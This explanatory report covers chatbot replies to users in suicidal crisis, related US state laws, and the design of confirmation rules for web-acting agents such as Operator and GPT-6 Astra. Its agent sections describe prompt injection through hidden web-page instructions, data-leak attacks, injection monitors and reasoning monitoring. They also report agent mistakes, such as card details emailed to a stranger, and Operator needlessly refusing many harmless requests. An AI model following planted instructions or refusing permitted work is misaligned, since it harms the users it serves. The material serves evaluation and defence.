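By OpenAI's figures, about 170,000 people a day use ChatGPT while showing signs of suicidal planning. The table shows how many people would receive a harmful reply at two hypothetical failure rates, assuming each person has one such conversation a week.

| Weekly users | People showing signs (0.15%) | Harmful replies if 1 in 100 fails | Harmful replies if 1 in 1,000 fails |
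|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 1,200,000 | 12,000 a week | 1,200 a week |
| 1 million | 1,500 | 15 a week | 3 every two weeks |
| 10,000 | 15 | 1 every seven weeks | 1 every 15 months |

Replies to users in crisis should come first, even though ranking risks by frequency alone would put them near the bottom of the list. If 5% of users received a badly formatted table each week, that fault would affect 40 million people, 33 times as many as showed signs of suicidal planning. But a death is irreversible, and a harmful reply to someone planning suicide is far more than 33 times as bad as an untidy table.

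A small developer like the one in the bottom row still has reason for concern. A companion app attracts lonely people, so the share of its users who are thinking about suicide could be much higher than ChatGPT's. If that share were 5% of 10,000 users, the app would have 500 such people a week, with perhaps no clinician on its staff.

None of these numbers can be converted into a number of deaths, because nobody has measured how often a chatbot's reply changes what a person does. A good reply might also save someone who would have died without the chatbot.

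### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built as a treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls their study the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. For four weeks, 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder could use Therabot, while 104 others stayed on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that users with anxiety or an eating disorder also did better than people on the waiting list.

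The 51% figure comes from comparing the same people before and after, so some of them might have improved anyway. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat. Comparing Therabot with one can't show whether it works better than a self-help book, let alone a human therapist.

Staff also read the conversations. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user mentioning suicide, and 13 times to correct Therabot's replies. At that rate, staff at a service with a million users would have to step in about 264,000 times every four weeks. The trial didn't test what would happen if a company offered Therabot without this supervision.

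Therabot helped people with eating disorders even though it wrote its own answers, like the later version of Tessa, so generated answers are not always too dangerous for these users. The important differences may be that Therabot's designers built and tested it for people with eating disorders and monitored what it wrote. The researchers warned that companion chatbots lack the training and evaluation needed to treat clinical-level symptoms.

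### Evidence of harm and failure

Evidence on general chatbots is weaker, partly because nobody could ethically assign suicidal people to an unsafe one. In a trial published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. By the end, people who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

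In October 2025, OpenAI compared how often an updated GPT-5 and two older models gave poor replies in difficult conversations. Software graded more than 1,000 conversations in each area, and clinicians graded a separate set.

| Area | Acceptable replies, August GPT-5 (software) | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 (software) | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) |
|---|---|---|---|
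| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so poor replies would be less common in ordinary use. The clinicians' results are probably a better measure of progress than the software's scores. OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to define a good reply for the software, so the software's high scores may partly reflect training to the test. Even so, nearly one in ten replies about suicide fell short.

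The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so a developer can't expect an automated judge to settle questions that divide psychiatrists. The developer can still keep a hard gate for replies that every clinician would reject, such as encouraging suicide or explaining how to do it.

### Conversations that last for weeks

Many safety tests use one message and one reply, but someone who treats a chatbot as a friend may exchange hundreds of messages with it. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a 20-reply conversation has a 2% chance of containing a harmful reply, and a 500-reply conversation has a 39% chance. Developers should therefore set the objective per conversation, or per user per month.

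Signs of suicide risk can also be spread across a long conversation. A user might say on Monday that they lost their job, say on Wednesday that they gave away their guitar, and ask on Friday for help with a goodbye letter. A filter that checks each message separately might miss the pattern.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which OpenAI says apply safety rules more consistently. OpenAI also planned to let people add trusted contacts. The following month, it reported more than 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations, but it doesn't define reliability. If the figure refers to whole conversations, up to one in 20 went wrong. If it refers to single replies, many more conversations could have gone wrong.

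### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars companion chatbots from operating in the state unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is more.

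From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This count is a poor measure of safety. An operator that showed a helpline number after every sad message would report more referrals than one that detected every real crisis with no false alarms, and the count leaves out people in crisis who got no referral. The law does require evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, so regulators could also ask what share of crises operators miss.

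Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law in memory of Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). SB 1119 replaces the parts of SB 243 that apply only to minors. The table compares the two laws, using the text of SB 1119 published by CalMatters (2026).

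| | SB 243's rules for minors | Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a minor | Users the operator knows are under 18 | The operator checks every user's age or protects everyone |
| Time | A reminder to take a break every three hours | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Crisis | No extra rule for minors | In an imminent threat, alert a linked parent or give direct access to a helpline |
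| Attachment | Disclose that the chatbot is AI | Reasonable measures against romantic interest, excessive flattery, claims to have feelings and encouraging emotional reliance |
| Checking | No audit | Risk assessment before release, and independent audits every two years, the first by 2029 for existing products |

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the law lets the operator either alert a parent or offer the child direct access to a helpline. Lecher omits the helpline option, writing that operators will have to alert parents. If an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable.

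Chatbots for under-18s must also not try to diagnose or treat them, unless the product is designed for that and regulated as a medical device. A company wanting to offer something like Therabot to 15-year-olds would therefore need to go through the medical regulator.

The law requires a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default for children. This may make children less likely to become attached to the chatbot, but a chatbot that couldn't remember a child's conversations on Monday and Wednesday wouldn't understand a goodbye letter on Friday. The law therefore exempts information needed to keep a child safe. Operators should also make sure that crisis help still works after the two-hour limit is reached.

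Other states have passed similar laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all 12 laws require operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Oregon's law also requires clinical expertise in deciding how the chatbot responds when someone keeps talking about suicide after receiving a helpline number. A developer should test this case even where no law requires it, because repeating the number may not help someone who has already ignored it. Connecticut bans offering a companion chatbot to minors if the developer could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

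Read literally, a rule about what a chatbot is capable of requires a failure rate of zero, which no test can prove. Newsom vetoed a California bill with a similar rule in 2025. According to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), the bill would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots couldn't encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures". Companies can meet that standard, but auditors have to decide how many failures are reasonable.

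### Age checks and exclusion

Protections for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. Under Adam's Law, apps will mostly rely on an age range from the phone's operating system. This doesn't work in a web browser, where California's draft rules would allow operators to estimate age from a face scan or check an identity document. Eichen and Leong note that the draft rules reject a user's own statement of age.

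A strict age check can keep out people who need help, such as an adult who wants to talk about suicide but doesn't want to upload a passport first. An operator can avoid age checks by giving everyone the protections for children, but adults would then face the two-hour daily limit too.

Some companies exclude children, as Character.AI did when it barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that bans and age verification cut children off from useful tools, and favours parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This argument is stronger for a homework assistant than for a companion that flirts with its users. Even for companions, a developer should find out where excluded teenagers go, because some will move to products with no crisis protocol.

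### Too many referrals or too few

A crisis detector that misses someone in crisis can contribute to a death. A detector that reacts to every mention of sadness also does harm. A person who describes a bereavement and receives a stock message with a phone number may feel dismissed and stop talking, and people who see the message every day may ignore it when they need it.

The rule for blocking passages in a fiction game can also help developers decide when a chatbot should respond to a possible crisis. It should respond when the chance of a crisis exceeds B / (B + L), where B is the harm from an unnecessary response and L is the harm from missing a crisis. In the table, L is 1,000 and the values of B are invented.

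| Response | Cost if unnecessary (B) | Respond when the chance of a crisis exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Add a helpline number to a normal reply | 1 | 0.1% |
| Ask directly whether the person is safe | 5 | 0.5% |
| Alert a parent | 50 | 4.8% |

On OpenAI's figures, 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so most messages would get a normal reply. The cut-off for alerting a parent is the highest because a false alarm reveals what the child said in confidence, and the parent may be the cause of the distress. Adam's Law prohibits an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm, but the operator often won't know enough to judge whether it would.

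The calculation assumes that each response would prevent the harm, but a phone number alone often won't. A chatbot can do more by continuing the conversation while it encourages the person to contact someone. For example, a reply to a frightened user published by OpenAI suggests a helpline, a friend or a doctor, then asks what feels most frightening.

A developer can measure both missed crises and unnecessary crisis messages with two sets of realistic conversations that clinicians have labelled. One set would contain clear crises, and missing any of them would block release. The other would contain grief, break-ups, a nurse's question about overdoses and a novelist's draft, and the developer might allow the chatbot to interrupt no more than 5% of them with a crisis message. Conversations on which the clinicians disagree belong in neither set. In those, asking the person directly whether they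 are safe is a small interruption and may resolve the doubt.

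## Operator: an agent that acts on websites

If GOV.UK Chat gives someone a wrong answer about tax, they can check it before they pay. An *agent*, a product that carries out tasks itself, could make the payment. When an agent books, buys, sends or deletes something by mistake, the action takes effect before anyone has checked it, and sometimes nobody can undo it.

In the newsletter AI Sprint, one user describes asking ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product, to find credit card information in his inbox and email it to him. The agent asked him to log in and warned him to watch what it did. It then misread one letter of his email address and sent his card details to a stranger before he could step in. This is only one person's account, but it illustrates how an agent can act on an error that the user could have corrected in a chatbot's draft.

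OpenAI released an earlier agent, Operator, to a small group of users in January 2025. Its model processed screenshots of a web browser and used a cursor and keyboard, so it could work on most websites without a special connection to them. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a public report on the product's risks and tests, describes how the company chose a rule for each kind of action. Other developers can still use this method, although the test results are out of date.

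### Three sources of harm

OpenAI sorted the risks by where the harm begins.

| Source | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Someone asks for chemicals used to make illegal drugs | Refusals, blocked websites and monitoring for abuse |
| The model's own mistake | Operator buys the wrong shoes | Confirmations and supervision |
| Instructions hidden in a web page or email | Text on a page tells Operator to do something the user doesn't want | Training, and a monitor that pauses the task |

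A safeguard against one of these risks may do nothing about another. Asking for confirmation doesn't stop a user who wants the chemicals, because that user will say yes. It works much better when the agent is about to buy the wrong shoes, because the user wants to catch the mistake. It helps against hidden instructions only if the user notices that the proposed action isn't part of the task.

### A rule for each action

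OpenAI distinguished *tasks*, what the user wants done, from *actions*, the steps Operator takes to do them. It graded both by how much they could harm the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse the result. It based four rules on these grades.

| Rule | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The step has no lasting effect outside the browser | Searching, adding items to a basket |
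| Ask for confirmation | The step completes something with outside effects | Buying, sending an email, deleting a calendar event |
| Require the user to watch | Mistakes on the website could be especially harmful | Using an email account |
| Refuse | The risk is too great | Trading shares, making bank transactions |

*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes Operator's instructions, which required the model to ask the user before the final step of any task with external side effects, but not before intermediate steps. In "watch mode", Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

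Reversibility is a useful but incomplete measure of severity. A developer can often judge it before launch, when nobody knows how often a mistake will happen. But some irreversible mistakes hardly matter, such as a typo in a thank-you email, and a mistake that is easy to correct can be dangerous if nobody notices it in time. In one of OpenAI's tests, Operator put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication. Changing the date takes seconds, but the user may discover the error only after missing a dose. A developer should therefore also ask how long a correction would take, how much it would cost and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time.

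### What the tests found

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before safeguards | 100 prompts resembling expected use | 13 mistakes, 5 of them hard to reverse or possibly severe |
| Asking for confirmation when needed | 607 tasks in 20 categories | 92% |
| Refusing harmful tasks | Not published | 97% |
| Refusing high-stakes tasks, such as bank transactions | Not published | 94% |
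| Following hidden instructions | 31 scenarios | 23%, compared with 62% without safeguards |
| Detecting hidden instructions with a separate monitor | 77 attempts | 99% |
| False alarms from that monitor | 13,704 ordinary screens | 46 |

Users could have reversed eight of the 13 mistakes within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, the misdated reminder and a wrong item in a food delivery. Because the test used only 100 prompts, the true rate of these more serious mistakes could be from about 2% to 11%.

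OpenAI reports that asking users to confirm actions reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it calculated this. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. For a 90% reduction, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes it asked them to confirm. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%. The system card doesn't report how many mistakes users caught.

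Operator failed to refuse 6% of high-stakes tasks, but it might still have asked for confirmation. If it failed to ask 8% of the time, and the two safeguards failed independently, about 0.5% of these tasks would go ahead without a refusal or a question (6% × 8%). But the safeguards may fail together, because a model that doesn't recognise a page as a bank transfer is unlikely to refuse or ask.

OpenAI deliberately made the first version of Operator cautious, so it refused more harmless requests. On a test of such requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o avoided needless refusals 90% of the time and Operator only 55%. That may be acceptable in a small trial, but a product that refuses nearly half of a set of harmless requests would frustrate a lot of people.

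### Detecting hidden instructions

OpenAI built the 31 scenarios from situations in which older versions of the model had followed hidden instructions. Warning the model about such instructions cut its failure rate from 62% to 47%. The final version failed in 23% of the scenarios, or about seven. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and judged only one truly concerning, and the separate monitor caught it.

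The monitor's 99% detection rate calls for some caution. After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the rate from 79% to 99% in a day. That was a fast repair, but the next new kind of attack could lower the rate again.

The monitor also wrongly flagged about one ordinary screen in 300, so a task that takes 50 screens would have roughly a 15% chance of an unnecessary pause. If one screen in 100,000 contained a real attack, the monitor would give about 340 false warnings for every real one.

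The same hidden instruction can do more harm in some settings than in others. When OpenAI offered the model to selected developers in March 2025, it warned that attacks could have a greater impact outside a browser, where an agent may be able to reach a computer's operating system. It advised developers to run the agent in an isolated environment and review its actions regularly.

### Ordering groceries, step by step

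OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking that agent to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The table applies Operator's rules to this task. The only addition is the list of replacements in the third row.

| Action | What could go wrong | Can anyone reverse it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for rice, salmon, eggs and miso | It chooses the wrong product | Yes, at no cost | Proceed |
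| Add items to the basket | It adds 40 eggs | Yes, until checkout | Proceed |
| Replace a product that is out of stock | The new miso contains barley, and a guest has coeliac disease | Yes, until the guest eats it | Proceed, but list replacements before checkout |
| Log in and enter card details | A fake shop gets the details | Only by cancelling the card | The user takes over |
| Place the order | The food goes to an old address | Often, until the shop packs it | Ask for confirmation |
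| Email the guests | A stranger gets the host's address | No | Ask for confirmation while the user watches |
| Move savings to cover the bill | The money goes to the wrong account | Often not | Refuse |

Under the takeover rule, the user types in passwords and payment details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator research preview*, Operator didn't collect or screenshot this information.

The most important confirmation comes just before the agent places the order, because that is the last moment when the user can correct the eggs, the miso and the address at no cost. One request can therefore cover several earlier steps, but only if it shows the right details. "Shall I place the order?" gives the user almost nothing to check. A better request would be "14 items for $63, to 12 Elm Street on Saturday at 8 a.m. White miso replaced with barley miso. Place the order?" This would also help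 the user notice if a hidden instruction on a product page had made the agent add a $200 gift card, because the total would look wrong.

### From Operator to GPT-6 Astra

In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and kept confirmations, watch mode and refusals. Two months later it released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with a research tool and could also run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares all three versions. Higher scores are better.

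| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when needed | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted attempts to make it fetch and leak private data | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than Operator with o3 at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse on the other three tests. It did better in a separate test of the most critical actions, asking for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages, so most of the missing confirmations must have involved less serious actions. As with GOV.UK Chat, a developer should set a separate objective for the most serious cases.

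OpenAI's September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, is much better at using a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often several models caused harmful or unwanted outcomes in tasks OpenAI chose to provoke such outcomes. *Auto-review* is an automated check that can deny an agent's proposed action.

| Model | Bad outcomes | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | 22.0% | 4.3% |
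| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not given |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not given |

These percentages can't be compared with Operator's 13 mistakes in 100, which came from ordinary tasks. OpenAI also ran the main comparison without the confirmation rules that its customers normally get. OpenAI designed the test, so a test designed by Anthropic might rank the models differently.

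Auto-review prevented about four-fifths of Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra's remaining failures may be hard for an automated reviewer to recognise too. For a weaker model, though, automated review can prevent many mistakes without asking the user anything.

OpenAI's current rules leave more to the model's judgement. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes reasonable assumptions about routine matters but waits for an answer on consequential ones. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before work continues. However, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

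Resistance to hidden instructions also rose, from 96.23% to 99.79% in OpenAI's automated attacks, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Failures fell 18-fold. But if each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an agent that met 100 of them would still have a 19% chance of following at least one.

Repeated attacks were far more successful against some earlier agents. Superalign reproduces Anthropic's results for one of them, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model controlled a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, with or without the safeguards. Limiting what an agent can reach may therefore protect users more than improving its ability to spot attacks.

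Later in September 2026, OpenAI added information about *dots*, "always-on" agents that run on Astra. Watch mode can't protect someone whose agent works while they are asleep, so the developer of such a product has to rely more on strict limits, automated review and confirmations that wait until the user is awake.

### Rating a use by autonomy and impact

OpenAI assigns rules to individual actions, but an organisation may first need to decide how much care a whole product requires. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a grid for engineering firms that use language models. One axis is *autonomy*, which has four levels.

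| Level | What the model does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Assisted | Improves material the person supplies | Makes every decision |
| 1: Guided | Suggests ideas or changes | Approves each one |
| 2: Supervised | Carries out defined tasks | Monitors and steps in when necessary |
| 3: Fully automated | Acts or decides | Uses the result without checking it |

The other side is *impact*. Low-impact mistakes have minimal or reversible consequences, medium-impact ones can spread into later work, and high-impact ones can seriously affect safety, reliability or legal compliance. Autonomy and impact together give a risk rating of minimal, low, medium or high. A minimal-risk tool needs only ordinary quality checks, while a high-risk one needs comprehensive validation, a fallback if it fails and a way for people to intervene at any time.

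Otten and colleagues' main example is a requirements checker. A *requirement* is a statement of what a product must do, such as "the brakes must respond quickly". The checker might flag "quickly" as vague and suggest "within 150 milliseconds". It works at level 1 because an engineer must approve every change. Its impact is medium because engineers may design and test the brakes to match a wrong number. Otten and colleagues rate the risk as low.

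That rating depends on the engineer reading each suggestion. They write that deviations are "detected immediately" when the user stays in charge, but they offer no evidence. An engineer who approves 200 changes in ten minutes is effectively using a level 3 tool, whatever level it was designed for.

Otten and colleagues recognise the problem in their other example, a system that decides whether a law applies to a situation. Its users know little about law, so they can't judge the answer. Otten and colleagues classify the system as fully automated and high-risk, and suggest having a legal expert check its conclusions. The same reasoning applies when an agent asks a user to confirm an action. A user can tell whether 40 eggs is too many, but may not know whether a change to their router's settings is safe.

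The grid is simple enough to use in a meeting, but it leaves out exposure, which in this setting would mean how many people use a model and how often. Otten and colleagues note that safety standards for cars and industrial equipment also consider exposure. They haven't yet developed ways to measure whether a product is reliable enough for its rating. The grid also gives a shopping agent one rating, although searching for rice and paying for it need different rules. A team could use the grid to decide how thoroughly to test the agent, then use OpenAI's method to set a rule for each action.

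### Singapore's guidance on agents

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers similar factors in more detail. Impact depends partly on whether an agent can change data or only read it, what private information it can see, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. IMDA points out that an action may be hard to reverse when it creates an obligation, such as a sale or a contract. Likelihood depends on how freely the agent can choose its own steps, how complex the task is, and how exposed the agent is to outside material such as web pages.

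IMDA advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

IMDA also prefers limits that the model cannot override. An instruction not to spend more than $100 may fail if the model misreads a price or follows a hidden instruction. A payment card with a $100 limit still limits spending to that amount in both cases. Terminal 3, a company in Hong Kong, applies this principle to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total payment, and separate hardware then blocks anything outside the authorised limits.

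One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can sort tasks by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent for its staff's IT requests:

- **60% of requests:** The agent handles simple ones, such as password resets, with the user's agreement but without an engineer.
- **30%:** The agent diagnoses faults, such as a failed connection between two systems, but an engineer must approve the repair.
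- **10%:** The agent doesn't touch high-risk work, such as changes to security settings.

Dayos audits a sample of the simple requests every two weeks and considers all simple requests reversible. That is too optimistic for access requests, which are in this group. The company can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but it can't make that person forget a confidential file they have read. A developer should judge whether the consequences of a change are reversible, as well as the change itself.

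### Too many confirmations or too few

Every confirmation request interrupts the user, and people who see too many may start approving them without reading. IMDA warns of this "alert fatigue" and of automation bias, which can also affect reviewers of medical notes and asylum summaries. But an agent that never asks for confirmation removes the user's last chance to prevent a mistake. The invented figures below compare three shopping agents that each prepare 1,000 orders, 50 of them wrong.

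| | Never asks | Asks once, at checkout | Asks at each of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of wrong orders the user catches | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong orders placed | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The agent that asks most often places four times as many wrong orders as the one that asks once. This result depends on how much attention users pay, so the developer has to measure that attention. If users still caught 90% of the wrong orders after 20 requests, asking at each step would prevent more mistakes than asking once, though few people would put up with it.

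A rough rule is to ask when:

**chance of a mistake × chance that the user catches it × harm avoided > cost of asking**

Suppose 5% of orders are wrong, each wrong order costs $20, and users catch 80% of the errors when the agent asks them to confirm at checkout. Asking then saves an average of 80 cents per order, which is probably worth a few seconds of the user's time. Asking before the agent adds each item to the basket saves almost nothing, because the user can correct the basket later. For a $5,000 transfer, even a 0.1% chance of sending the money to the wrong person justifies asking, because catching 80% of those errors saves an average of $4 per transfer.

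IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that people approve everything, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A developer can find out which by planting errors, as with the asylum summaries. Here, volunteers would use the agent to order from a fake shop, and the developer would put the wrong address in some of the orders. If the volunteers approve most of those orders, the developer should redesign how the agent asks for approval before making it ask more often.

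Companies can also reduce the number of approval requests by setting different rules for different actions. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to change them, which lasts only for the current session. Users can permanently approve a routine command for a project, but the agent asks again if a later version of the command looks suspicious. Permanent approval saves time, but it relies on software to recognise when a familiar command has become dangerous.

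Making an action reversible is often the best way to avoid asking the user for confirmation. An agent can move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, or hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. A shop can let customers cancel an order until packing starts. The developer can then save confirmations for actions that remain hard to undo, such as paying a stranger. Users are more likely to read these requests if they seldom see them.
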